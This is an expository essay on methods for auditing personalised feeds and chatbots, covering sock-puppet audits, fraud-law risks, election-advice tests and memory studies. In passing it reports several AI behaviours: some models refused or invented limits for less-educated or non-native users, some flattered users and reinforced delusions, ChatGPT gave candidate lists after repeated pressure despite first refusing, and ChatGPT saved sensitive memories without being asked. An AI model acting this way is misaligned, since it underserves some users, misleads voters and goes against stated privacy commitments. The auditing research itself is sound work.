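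Morosini and colleagues' main defence is that they assigned the conditions at random within each persona. A difference between two groups of otherwise identical accounts therefore shows that X responded to the signal, even if few real users resemble the persona. This is a good way to establish whether an effect exists, but it doesn't show how many people the effect reaches. They suggest running hundreds of personas in future.

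Another objection is that AI agents behave unlike people, and here they clearly did. The agents opened the replies to 57% of the posts they saw, liked 6%, and followed only 13 authors in more than 240,000 decisions. GPT-4o judged each post with no memory of the previous one. The time an account spent on a post depended on how long the model took to answer, which could matter if X, like TikTok, learns from how long people look at posts.

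Morosini and colleagues respond that the agents can imitate people imperfectly, as long as they behave the same way in every condition and realistically enough to trigger personalisation. If GPT-4o's oddities shift the results of every condition by the same amount, they cancel when the auditor subtracts one condition from another. But the researchers' own results suggest that a signal's effect depends on how the account behaves. If X responds to a woman's name differently for a progressive than for a conservative, it may also respond differently for an account that opens the replies to every other post. The subtraction is still valid for these agents, but the result could be different for people.

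Platforms may also treat such accounts as suspicious. Mosnar and colleagues lost five accounts to bans during their TikTok audit and found 15 more banned afterwards, while Pecher and colleagues lost none. On X, the researchers imitated human pauses and gave each account an IP address in the right state. Accounts stayed active for about the same time in every condition, so bans probably didn't distort the comparison. X could still have given all the accounts a feed it reserves for suspected bots. The researchers also concede that every account was new, and that X may rely more on age or gender when it has little account history.

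### Legal risks of false accounts

A sock puppet gives the platform a false name and often a false age. In the United States, researchers who do this have mostly worried about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, and about platforms' terms of service. Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025), in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, argue that they should worry about fraud as well. The broadest federal law is the one on wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison. A prosecutor has to show four things:

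1. The defendant deceived someone about something material, meaning something that could influence the other party's decision.
2. The defendant intended to defraud.
3. The scheme used interstate communications, which for many courts includes anything sent over the internet.
4. The scheme would have cost the victim money or property if it had succeeded.

The fourth requirement is probably the hardest to meet when an account only reads a free feed. But the Supreme Court has treated confidential business information as property since 1987, so a platform could argue that an audit extracted its secrets. A ruling on undercover journalism offers researchers some protection. In 1995 a federal appeals court rejected a fraud claim over a television investigation of an eye clinic, partly because a plan to expose bad practices is not a fraudulent scheme. Courts also have not settled how the law applies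 when only a computer is deceived.

The law has since become less favourable to researchers in one respect. In May 2025 the Supreme Court held in *Kousisis v. United States* that wire fraud does not require the victim to lose money overall, as the Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025) explains. The case concerned a painting contractor who won public contracts by lying about his supplier and then did satisfactory work. An auditor who pays full price for a chatbot subscription under an invented name therefore can't rely on the defence that the company lost no money. The auditor could still argue that the name was not material, but the court left open how strict the test for materiality should be.

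Morosini and colleagues had clearance from their ethics board, worked with a law clinic and cite a court case in which researchers challenged the anti-hacking law. According to Xiao and colleagues, the judge in that case recognised a free-speech interest in harmlessly misrepresenting one's identity to websites, but dismissed the case because the anti-hacking law did not cover the research. The decision doesn't settle what happens if a platform sues for breach of contract or a prosecutor alleges fraud. Pecher and colleagues, who work in Slovakia, rely instead on a provision of the EU's Digital Services Act on researchers' access to data.

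Xiao and colleagues advise researchers to ask the platform's permission where feasible, deceive no more than the study requires, pay the normal price for any paid service, and avoid collecting confidential information. They also recommend invented names that don't match real people. Permission would remove most of the legal risk, but a company that knows about an audit could try to influence it. The remaining risk varies by researcher. A graduate student on a visa, for example, has more to lose from a fraud conviction than a tenured professor.

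## Chatbots tested with invented voters and other profiles

The simulated users on X needed days of liking and following to build up a history, but a chatbot can tailor its first answer because people often describe themselves in the same message as their question. An auditor can enter an invented person's details, record the answer and start again as somebody else a few seconds later. The Dutch data protection authority used this method before the parliamentary election of 29 October 2025 to test whether chatbots recommend the right party to each voter.

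### A regulator's test of voting advice

*Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026) describes how Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens built voter profiles using statements from StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established Dutch voting aids. On these websites, a voter responds to about 30 policy statements and sees which parties hold the most similar positions. Each profile matched the positions of a particular party. The authority asked four chatbots for the three most suitable parties for each profile, then checked whether the advice fitted the party the profile was based on.

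Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, in *Fact check*, report that the chatbots were ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, and that there were 200 profiles for each party in parliament. Fifteen parties had seats, which would make 3,000 profiles, but Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) gives a total of 1,500. Each voting aid probably supplied 1,500 profiles, or 100 per party, which would make both figures right.

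Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that the same two parties came first in over 56% of cases, and in over 80% for one chatbot. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) identifies them as the PVV, Geert Wilders's hard-right party, with 30%, and GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and social democrats, with 25%. Four smaller parties, BBB, CDA, SGP and DENK, almost never came first, even for profiles that matched their positions exactly.

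If the authority divided the profiles equally among 15 parties, a chatbot that made no mistakes would have put one of those two parties first for 2 in every 15 profiles, or 13%. The rest of the table is calculated from that figure.

| | All four chatbots | Most extreme chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA ranked first | 56% | 80% |
| Same share if every answer were right | 13% | 13% |
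| Wrong first choices, at least | 43% | 67% |
| Profiles of the other 13 parties that got one of these two, at least | 49% | 77% |

These are minimums, because they assume that every PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA profile got the right party and that the chatbots never confused two of the other 13 parties. But they count only first choices, and a voter whose best match came second on the list would still have seen that party's name.

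The errors followed a pattern that the authority calls a "vacuum-cleaner effect". The chatbots matched most progressive profiles to GroenLinks-PvdA and most conservative ones to the PVV, and almost never chose parties in the centre. They could therefore usually tell left-wing profiles from right-wing ones, but a chatbot that always named the biggest party on the correct side would still be wrong for 13 of the 15 parties.

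Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a system that works by statistical prediction may favor a large party on the voter's side as a safe choice, and that AI can fail to separate parties with similar views. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the chatbots recommended JA21, a fairly young right-wing party with less media coverage, surprisingly often. An auditor could test the explanation by replacing the party names with letters and supplying each party's positions. If the errors disappeared, the cause would be the names or the chatbot's outdated knowledge of the parties; otherwise, it would be that the chatbot is bad at comparing lists of positions.

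### Why the test needs a right answer

A counterfactual pair would not have revealed much here. Two voters with different opinions should get different advice, so a difference between their answers isn't evidence of an error. If the chatbot advised both a Christian Democrat and a farmers' party supporter to vote for the PVV, a comparison would also show equal treatment even though both answers were wrong.

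With a reference answer for each profile, the auditor can score each response individually and then compare groups. The Dutch results give at least a rough idea of all four target quantities from the first section. The overall error rate for first choices was at least 43%. The worst-served groups, such as CDA supporters, got the wrong party almost every time. The gap between them and the best-served group must have been large, because the correct answers had to come mostly from other groups' profiles. The errors leaned away from the centre in both directions, so the slant would nearly cancel out in an average.

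The number of profiles was more than enough for findings this large. With 200 profiles for a party, a 50% error rate has a margin of error of about seven points. If none of the 200 got the right party, the true success rate would very likely be below 1.5%. But both calculations assume that the profiles are independent, and they aren't, because each party's profiles are slight variations on its programme.

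Using an equal number of profiles per party is a good way to find out which voters a chatbot serves badly, but it overstates how many people get bad advice if the two favoured parties are popular. Suppose 30% of real users supported either party and always got the right answer. If the chatbots misdirected half of everyone else, they would misdirect 35% of users, compared with 43% of the profiles. The auditor can reweight the results afterwards to match real users, whereas a sample that copied the electorate might have included only a handful of SGP supporters.

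People who ask chatbots for political advice also tend to be younger than the electorate. The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) describes a survey of 1,220 Dutch citizens, in which 17.2% of those aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask AI for political advice, compared with 8.4% of those aged 35 to 54 and 5.9% of older people. If people do what they told the survey, a chatbot that made errors equally often for every age group would still misadvise nearly three times as large a share of people aged 18 to 34 as of people aged 55 and over.

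### Whether the voting aids are right

The authority itself stresses that StemWijzer and Kieskompas do not give voting advice. They show where the parties stand and which ones best fit the user's preferences. That makes them an odd standard for judging advice, and their results also depend on which statements they include.

Suppose a voter fills in a voting aid and agrees with Party L on two statements about climate and with Party C on three about the economy. Party C wins by three matches to two. If she gives climate double weight, Party L wins by four points to three. A second voting aid with three climate statements and two economic ones might also have put Party L first. Utrecht University's *Hulp bij de stemhulp*, a leaflet for voters, warns that the Dutch aids cover different themes with little overlap, which partly explains why their results can differ. It recommends filling in more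 than one.

This objection is serious for a voter whose opinions fall between parties. It is much weaker when the profile copies all of a party's positions, because no choice of weights can then make another party a better match. Another party could at most tie, if it held the same position on every statement that counts. The most convincing part of the Dutch test is therefore the finding that the CDA almost never came first, even for profiles that matched it exactly.

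An auditor could make the rest equally convincing by dividing the profiles into clear and close cases. In a clear case, the same party wins under any reasonable weighting, and the chatbot should get nearly all of these cases right. In a close case, the auditor could accept any party that wins under at least one reasonable weighting. The auditor would need to report error rates separately for the two groups, since a chatbot that fails only on close cases has a much smaller problem than one that fails on exact matches.

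A broader objection is that a good adviser might consider more than a voter's 30 opinions. People also vote for leaders they trust or for a party that could join a coalition. A chatbot could defensibly recommend a large party because a small one had little chance of governing, but it would have to explain that reasoning and know that the voter cares about a party's chances of governing. A profile that contains only policy opinions gives it no grounds for assuming so.

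Some reference answers are less debatable. Before the Dutch municipal elections of March 2026, local media reported that an AI voting aid called keus.nl was recommending parties that did not exist. Checking the list of parties on the ballot is enough to catch this error. Ministerie van BZK's *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker (ChristenUnie) over het bericht dat AI-gegenereerde stemhulpen kiezers misleiden* (2026), a briefing for the interior minister, adds that such voting aids asked about subjects outside a council's powers. In written answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2026), the Dutch lower house, the government noted that keus.nl was based on Claude and concluded that answers from such models remain unreliable even under very strict instructions. The founder of keus.nl has taken the site offline.

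Some developers avoid an uncertain standard by giving the chatbot a fixed source. Wahl.Chat, which a team of researchers launched before Germany's election in February 2025, relies on party manifestos and tells the user when a party has not addressed a question, as its co-founder Michel Schimpf told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien. An auditor can compare its explanation of a party's climate policy with the manifesto, sentence by sentence, as with the stroke trial. General chatbots have no such document, so the Dutch authority could score only the recommendation.

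### Tests in Hungary and Japan

Before the 2026 Hungarian election, Liberties' *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026) gave ChatGPT and Gemini sets of beliefs that matched party positions. It asked for either a recommendation or each party's percentage match, and concluded that neither system gave reliable guidance. A percentage allows a stricter check than a ranking. If a profile agrees with a party on 24 of 30 statements, and all statements count equally, the match is 80%. A chatbot that reports 60% is wrong even if it ranks the parties in the right order.

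During Japan's snap election in early 2026, Miyazaki and Hall tested which parts of a voter's profile affect the advice models give. They sent 36,300 synthetic voter profiles to five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, varying the voter's gender, region, type of area and policy views. The models had to choose from the eleven parties on the proportional ballot, where people vote for a party and have less reason to vote tactically. Policy views moved the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while demographic details moved them by 0.5 to 7.

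This is mostly reassuring, since the advice should depend on policy. An effect of seven points is still a concern, because it means that a change of gender or region would alter the advice for up to seven in 100 voters with the same opinions. The smallest effects may be due to chance. Even if all 36,300 answers were pooled, a difference between men and women would have a margin of error of about one point for a party that the models recommended half the time.

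The Japanese and Dutch results are compatible. A chatbot that sends every left-wing voter to one party and every right-wing voter to another responds very strongly to policy, so it would do well on a test of whether policy matters, but it would still give most voters the wrong advice. The two designs work better together. An auditor could take an exact CDA profile, add "I am a woman from Groningen" or "I am a man from Rotterdam", and record both whether the advice changes and whether it is right.

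Most of Miyazaki and Hall's models were cheaper 2025 versions, such as GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* describes a repeat of the basic experiment in March 2026 with the most capable models then available, including Anthropic's. Companies have since replaced those models too, and the chatbots that the Dutch authority tested are more than a year old. The authority carried out a second study and planned to give it to the interior minister on 12 March 2026, according to the ministry's briefing. Because these products change every few months, audits of them need to be repeated, preferably with the same profiles.

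### The same factual question from different people

Unlike voting advice, which should vary with the voter, the answer to a factual question should usually be the same for everyone. Answers given to every profile can therefore be checked against one reference answer, and any consistent difference in accuracy between profiles is a fault.

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara used this design in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024). They put short invented biographies before questions from two standard tests, one of science knowledge and one of common misconceptions. The biographies varied the user's education, command of English and country of origin. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 all tended to do worse for users with less education or weaker English. Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11% of questions from less educated, non-native speakers, compared with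 3.6% when it got no biography. All three models are now obsolete, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products.

An auditor has to decide how to count those refusals. If a chatbot answers 90 of 100 questions, all correctly, and declines the other ten, it is 100% accurate on the questions it answered and 90% accurate on the questions people asked. The second figure is better for comparing groups, because a person who gets no answer is also badly served. For voting advice, however, a refusal counts as a success, because the Dutch authority wants chatbots to decline. It found that the safeguards companies had promised often did not work. A chatbot that declined to advise CDA supporters but advised PVV supporters would treat the two groups unequally even if all its advice were right.

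*Who's Asking?* (2025) covers a wider range of details that users might disclose, including their expertise and beliefs. These details changed how accurately models answered factual questions. They also led some models to refuse, some to invent limits on what they could do, and some to confuse the user's role with their own. An audit that records only "right" or "wrong" would not distinguish these failures, though each probably needs a different fix.

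The effects are often small, so the auditor should compare answers question by question. Suppose a chatbot gets 1,000 questions twice, once with a profile and once without. It answers 40 correctly only without the profile and 20 correctly only with it. The other 940 come out the same both times and reveal nothing about the profile's effect. A standard test uses only the questions that changed:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

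With b at 40 and c at 20, z is about 2.6, and chance would produce a value at least that far from zero only about once in 100 tests. If the auditor ignored the pairing and compared 80% accuracy with 78% as if the answers came from separate sets of questions, the difference would be only about 1.1 times its standard error, and the auditor would probably dismiss it.

Tests with user histories need an additional control for prompt length. The simulated learners in Sun and colleagues' study did worse when their teacher could see a user's history, but a history also lengthens the prompt, and models can answer less accurately when a prompt is long. An auditor could test the chatbot with no history, then with an irrelevant text of the same length as the user's history, then with the history itself. If accuracy were 90%, 85% and 82%, five of the eight percentage points lost would be due to length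 and three to the history's content. Repeating the test with 10, 50 and 200 past conversations would show whether errors accumulate as people keep using the product.

### When a copy of the chatbot is good enough

Most profile experiments query a model through an API, which bypasses the product's hidden instructions, web search, memory and filters. Any of these could create or remove a difference between users. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke address this problem in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025). They reviewed the usual tests for dialect bias in language models and concluded that auditors can't simply reuse them on chatbots. The tests often rely on existing texts, such as social media posts, that nobody would send to a customer service bot, and they measure outcomes that the bot's users would never encounter.

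Their framework instead generates the kind of questions customers ask, writes them in several dialects, and measures whether the chatbot serves each group equally well. An auditor only needs to be able to send messages to the live product. In their test, Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, gave worse answers to questions in minoritised dialects of English, and typing errors widened the gap.

The same reasoning helps an auditor decide whether a copy is adequate. An auditor can test the model alone to find out whether it associates a dialect with lower intelligence. To find out whether customers who write in that dialect get worse help, the auditor needs a copy that includes whatever could affect the help they get. For example, a shopping bot that searches a product catalogue might fail because the search program doesn't recognise a dialect word, and testing only the language model would not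 reveal this.

When the auditor can't tell which components matter, a small test on the real product can answer the question. The auditor runs all the profiles on the copy and a random sample of them on the product, then compares the gaps between groups in the two sets of results. In this invented example, the copy is less accurate than either product.

| | Group 1 accuracy | Group 2 accuracy | Gap |
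|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Product X | 95% | 85% | 10 points |
| Product Y | 95% | 94% | 1 point |

The copy is a good substitute for Product X if the auditor only wants to know the gap, even though its accuracy is five points too low. For Product Y, it would lead to a false accusation. Asking the product about 400 questions per group would measure a gap of this size to within five points, which is enough to tell X from Y. The auditor has to repeat the check after a major update, and it covers only the groups and subjects in the sample.

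### What "I am a nurse aged 50" stands for

A typed profile is a reasonable stand-in for a user who describes themselves in the same words, as many people do, especially when they ask about health or money. The auditor also knows exactly how two requests differ, which is almost never the case with requests from two real users.

The profile is a much poorer substitute for nurses aged 50 in general. Most of them ask without mentioning their job or age, so the chatbot has to infer these from how they write. Kearney and colleagues found that real conversations shifted answers to factual questions even when no profile was stated. A nurse might use clinical abbreviations, ask a sharper follow-up question, or notice that a dose is wrong and object. The invented nurse does these things only if the auditor writes them in, and an auditor who relies on imagination may end up testing a stereotype.

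The sentence also contains more than one piece of information. "Nurse" suggests medical knowledge, so a chatbot can sensibly leave out the definition of a stroke for her. If it also left out the dizziness, the auditor could not tell from that one profile whether it had assumed that she already knew, or had responded to her age or to a guess about her gender. To separate these possibilities, the auditor would need more profiles, such as a male nurse, a nurse aged 25 and an accountant aged 50. Tests that change only a first name avoid the problem of expertise, but a name can suggest class and ethnicity as well as gender.

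Stating a trait can also produce a larger effect than having it. A person who opens with "I have little education" makes her education part of the question, and a model may respond by simplifying. Someone with the same education who just asks about the drug might get the standard answer, or a worse one if the system has inferred her education from two years of saved conversations and acts on it every time. Tests with typed profiles can't show which of these happens, because only real accounts contain that kind of history.

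## An audit of ChatGPT in users' own accounts

Shortly before the US midterm elections of November 2026, researchers at Princeton University ran a field audit in which 160 ChatGPT users asked election questions in their own accounts, with ChatGPT's memory switched on and off (Algorithms+Elections Project, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026).

The participants lived in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. They first answered a survey about their party, ideology and voting plans. The researchers never passed these answers to ChatGPT, so any information it had about a participant's politics came from earlier use of the account. Each participant then installed a browser extension that sent questions through their account and recorded the replies. The questions were about where the Senate candidates stood on an issue, how tariffs had affected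 the country, local election news, or whom to vote for if the user cared most about, for example, the cost of living.

Between 31 October and 3 November, the extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Participants read every answer before sharing it and could hide any part, and a program removed sensitive details. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, then rated the slant of each answer on a scale from −3 (strongly pro-Democratic) to +3 (strongly pro-Republican). They received the four answers to each question together, in shuffled order and without labels showing which had used memory. An answer that mentioned the user's job could still have revealed that memory was on.

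### Subtracting chance from slant

Asking twice in each setting gives the auditor a measure of repeat variation, much as the control accounts did in the search audits. The calculation is

memory effect = average gap between a memory-on and a memory-off answer − average gap between two memory-off answers

where the gap is the size of the difference between two ratings, whichever way it runs. Suppose a Democrat's answers about tariffs are rated −2 and −2 with memory on, and −1 and 0 with it off. The four possible on-off pairs have gaps of 1, 2, 1 and 2, which average 1.5. The two memory-off answers differ by 1, so the effect is 0.5 points. An auditor who had asked only once in each setting would have found a gap of one or two points and blamed all of it on memory.

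This measure can count extra randomness as slant. Suppose every memory-off answer to a question scored 0, and memory-on answers scored +1 or −1 with equal probability. Memory would have made the answers more erratic without changing their average, but the formula would still give an effect of one point.

The formula can also miss a real shift, as the same subtraction can when an auditor counts dizziness warnings. If answers with memory off are split evenly between 0 and +1, the formula gives an effect of zero even if turning memory on raises the share of +1 answers to three-quarters.

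Both problems shrink if the auditor also accounts for the variation between the two memory-on answers, for example by averaging the gap between them with the gap between the two memory-off answers and subtracting that average. In the first example the effect would fall from 1 to 0.5, and in the second it would rise from zero to 0.06. The Princeton post is unclear about which baseline the audit used. Its summary describes the baseline as two non-personalised answers, while its diagram caption refers to answers in the same setting.

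The researchers also measured how far memory moved the answers towards each participant's own party. Extra randomness can't produce a shift like that, because random movements towards and away from the party cancel out in the average.

### A tenth of a point

Memory-on and memory-off answers differed by 0.12 standard deviations (about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale) more than two memory-off answers differed from each other. Chance would produce a difference this large less than once in 1,000 tests.

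Memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party, or about 0.08 points by the same conversion. That is the same average shift as moving one answer in 12 by one point. The evidence for this result is weaker (p < 0.05). If the p-value was close to that threshold, the true shift could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.2 standard deviations.

If Democrats' and Republicans' answers moved equally far, memory pushed the two groups about 0.17 points apart. With equal numbers of each, the average slant across all users would not have changed.

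The researchers give two examples in which turning memory on changed the rating far more than average. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off, and one rated −3 that recommended the Democratic candidate with memory on. For a Republican in Ohio whose main concern was the price of prescription drugs, the rating rose from −1.5 without memory to 0 with it.

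The Republican's answer became more neutral by moving towards the user's party. This is a problem for the researchers' first conclusion, that personalised responses "contain more partisan slant", because the gap measures how much two answers differ, not how far either is from neutral. Comparing the average distance from zero in the two settings would test that conclusion directly.

Outright recommendations were very rare. The judges found two in 576 voting-advice answers, both with memory on. Two cases are too few to show that memory makes recommendations more likely, since both would have had memory on a quarter of the time by chance alone. The slant seems to have come mostly from emphasis, and memory changed it most for questions about news. The researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone. Answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less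 often, according to a passage quoted by Tameez (2026), in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*

The judges rated which side an answer favoured without comparing it to a source, so none of these numbers measures faithfulness. Suppose ChatGPT remembers that a user grows soybeans, so it starts its answer about tariffs with the loss of export markets. The judges might rate that answer as more Democratic, even though every sentence is true and relevant to a soybean farmer. Another answer might get the same rating because it left out the tariffs' main benefit. To tell the two apart, an auditor would need to decide in advance which facts any answer about tariffs should include.

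The numbers may also change. The researchers published them on 9 November, six days after the election, and called them preliminary. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) reposted the findings on 18 November. CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) has the same main results and still lists a more complete report with additional experiments as forthcoming. That report does not appear to be public yet.

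### What ChatGPT remembers

The Princeton audit measured the effect of memory without examining what ChatGPT had stored about each person. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the stored information but not its effect. Eighty ChatGPT users requested their data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. They then gave the data to the researchers, a method called data donation.

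The files show how a memory forms:

1. The user writes a message, usually about something else.
2. ChatGPT picks out a detail that might be useful in future conversations and calls an internal tool named "bio".
3. The tool saves the detail as a short note, or updates or deletes an old one.
4. ChatGPT can draw on the note in later conversations.

Each use of the tool left a record, so the researchers could match 2,050 notes to the messages that triggered them. In conversations that produced at least one note, about one message in 11 triggered a note.

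Only 4% of those messages contained a request such as "remember" or "note that". ChatGPT saved the other 96% of the notes without being asked. About 28% of the notes contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 52% contained something psychological, such as a user's fear of failure when making career decisions. More than half of the participants had at least one note in the categories that the GDPR protects most strictly, which include health and political opinions. OpenAI stated in its documentation that ChatGPT would not proactively save sensitive information. These percentages are rough because the notes were sorted using GPT-4o, whose labels for personal data matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time. Users can review and delete the notes, but CJR (2026), an American magazine about journalism, reports that researchers have found users have less control than the companies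 suggest.

Dash and colleagues found that 84% of the notes were directly grounded in what the user had told ChatGPT, which is fairly good, but more than 300 were not. A memory is a kind of summary of the conversation, and a mistake in it can affect many later answers. If a woman asks about her mother's kidney disease and ChatGPT records that she has the disease herself, it might later tell her that the stroke trial excluded people like her.

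Fifteen of the 80 donors had no notes at all. Switching on an empty memory should change nothing, so users like these would lower the average shift in an audit like Princeton's. If the same proportion of the Princeton participants had shown no shift for this reason, the average of 0.10 would correspond to about 0.12 for everyone else. The real proportion was probably lower, because the Princeton researchers describe a memory system that also synthesises past conversations.

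Even with memory off, models can often still access a user's full name, approximate location and data about how they use the product, according to the Algorithms+Elections Project. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) note that ChatGPT also retains opinions and preferences through custom instructions, which users write themselves. Comparing memory on with memory off therefore doesn't measure the effect of anything that stays the same in both settings.

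The two methods would be more informative together. If the Princeton participants had also donated their memories, the researchers could have tested whether answers shifted more for people whose memories mentioned politics. They could also have checked whether the audit added to those memories. If a question begins "I care most about my cost of living", ChatGPT could save that as a new memory, which could affect the next answer and remain in the participant's account after the study.

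### What tests through the API miss

Few audits of political answers use real accounts. The Princeton researchers criticise the LLM Election Observatory, among others, for not considering how people use chatbots. The Observatory, a dashboard from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tracks in real time how chatbots answer questions about the midterms (Abazorius, 2026, *Q&A*). A dashboard can repeat its questions for months, whereas the Princeton audit covered four days. But a dashboard can't show how ChatGPT answers a user with two years of chat history.

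The API and the consumer product can differ even without memory. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared them in 56 conversations about subjects such as conspiracy theories and mania. The researchers tried each of 14 opening messages with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, both through the API and on the website. Another language model played the user for 20 turns. Two research assistants graded the replies for harmful behaviours, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, and for helpful ones, such as suggesting outside support.

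ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website. ChatGPT-5 showed more on the website, though the difference was smaller. An auditor therefore can't use a fixed correction to convert API results into website results. The improvement from ChatGPT-4o to ChatGPT-5 also looked larger through the API. On the website, ChatGPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour as ChatGPT-5, and the other results imply a ratio of about six or more through the API.

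Each condition had only 14 conversations, so the exact ratios are uncertain. The same API model also behaved in opposite ways in tests two months apart, so an auditor who compares the API with the website should test both in the same week. The website conversations used temporary chats, so memory can't explain the website's differences from the API. Hidden instructions or filters might explain them, since OpenAI's documentation presented these API models as a way to evaluate the ones on the website.

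Auditors keep using the API partly because chatbot websites are hard to automate. For *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) entered 100 sensitive statements into the ChatGPT and Gemini websites by hand because their script could not submit them. An AI judge classified 18% of each chatbot's website answers as moderated, compared with 13% of ChatGPT's API answers and 9% of Gemini's. The judge's labels often differed from those of the human annotators, which makes these differences less certain. A browser extension in a volunteer's account can send many more questions than a researcher can type in.

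Developer access became a public dispute just before the midterms. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) announced the results of an analysis of 151,872 answers from seven AI products, commissioned by Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit Gardner founded. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics, such as registration deadlines, were inaccurate or outdated. Claude was wrong in one in three answers, and ChatGPT in one in ten.

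McQue (2026) covered the study for the American broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because part of the research had used an API. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of NPR's report, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), the nonprofit replied that it had checked Claude's API answers against its web answers internally and found them comparable.

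The findings of Kirgis and colleagues make Anthropic's objection reasonable, but they don't show that Claude's website gives better answers. ChatGPT-5 did worse on the website than through the API. The nonprofit made the right kind of comparison, but "comparable" could mean equal error rates or just similar-looking text. Questions about registration deadlines would be a good way to settle this because each has one correct answer. Either side could put the same questions to the API and the website on the same day and publish both error rates.

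In NPR's own test, reporters posed as three New York voters and asked five chatbots for recommendations. All five declined at first, but after two or three prompts, some of which claimed that the user was in a hurry, ChatGPT gave lists of candidates to both the liberal and the conservative voter. ChatGPT almost never recommended anyone in the Princeton extension, which did not apply that kind of pressure. ChatGPT may therefore refuse a first request but give recommendations when the user insists.

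OpenAI objected that NPR's experiment had set out to elicit a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. That is a fair point about frequency, but it also applies to the Princeton audit, in which political scientists chose the questions, although the accounts were real. How often voters press a chatbot for a name can be measured only from their actual conversations.

### Who takes part and what they hide

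Anyone who joins a field audit has to let strangers' software act in an account that may contain years of private conversations. People who have asked ChatGPT about an illness, a divorce or their immigration status have good reasons to refuse, and the memories it has saved about them may affect its answers more than most users' memories do.

Recruitment can also favour heavy users. Dash and colleagues recruited their donors through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies, and each donor needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. Nearly three-quarters were men, and two-thirds were under 35. ChatGPT has probably stored more memories about people in a sample like this than about its average user.

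An unrepresentative sample biases the on-off comparison less than it biases an overall average. Each Princeton participant is compared with themselves, so the effect is valid for those 160 people even if they are unlike other users. The effect may be larger or smaller for people who would never install the extension.

Redaction is harder to deal with, because participants will probably hide more in answers that use memory, which are more likely to contain personal details. Suppose ChatGPT tells someone that, since her son works for the Border Patrol, she may prefer the Republican candidate's record. If she hides that sentence, the judges see a neutral answer and the measured shift is too small. Hiding a sentence that balanced the answer would make the shift too large. The judges could also infer from visible gaps which answers used memory.

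Auditors should at least report how much text participants hid in each setting. They could also have a small model on the participant's computer rate the full answer and send back only the score. This would also protect relatives such as the son in the Border Patrol, who never agreed to take part and isn't covered by his mother's consent.

### Whether users notice

Some of these problems would disappear if users audited the answers they receive. They wouldn't have to share anything private, and they know things an outsider can't, such as whether ChatGPT has confused them with their mother. But they would have to be able to tell when an answer was tailored to them.

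*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that they would. In this Google DeepMind study, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot with no personal information, one with summaries of earlier conversations, or one with a summary of the person's answers to a long survey.

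Repeated use affected how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed more than personalisation did. But people with a personalised chatbot sought advice and shared information differently from those without one. Tailoring can apparently change what people do without much changing their opinion of the chatbot, so satisfaction ratings are a poor way to detect tailoring.

The study is only indirect evidence about distortion. Advice about a difficult sister rarely has a source to check it against, and rating a chatbot's usefulness is different from looking for a slant. People told what to look for might be better at spotting one, but a shift of 0.08 points would be hard to see even with several answers side by side.

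The Princeton design could test this directly, because participants already read all four answers to each question before sharing them. The researchers could shuffle the answers and ask participants which two had used memory. There are six possible pairs, so if all 160 participants guessed at random on one question, about 27 would pick the right pair.

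## How Google, the Washington Post and OpenAI checked their own output

The Princeton researchers had to recruit volunteers because nobody outside OpenAI can see the answers ChatGPT gives other users. A company that runs such a system can see every version and the profile that produced it. Google, the Washington Post and OpenAI have all checked their own tailored output. Google and OpenAI published their results, while the Post's became public because someone shared an internal review with a reporter.

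### Textbook chapters rewritten for each student

Learn Your Way is an experimental Google tool that rewrites textbook chapters to suit a student's school grade and interests. *Towards an AI-Augmented Textbook* (Martín, Globerson and colleagues, 2025) describes the process:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, rewrites the chapter at the student's reading level while trying to keep all of its content.
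2. It replaces some examples with ones about the student's chosen interest, and the tool highlights the new passages.
3. It turns the rewritten text into slides, an audio lesson and a mind map.

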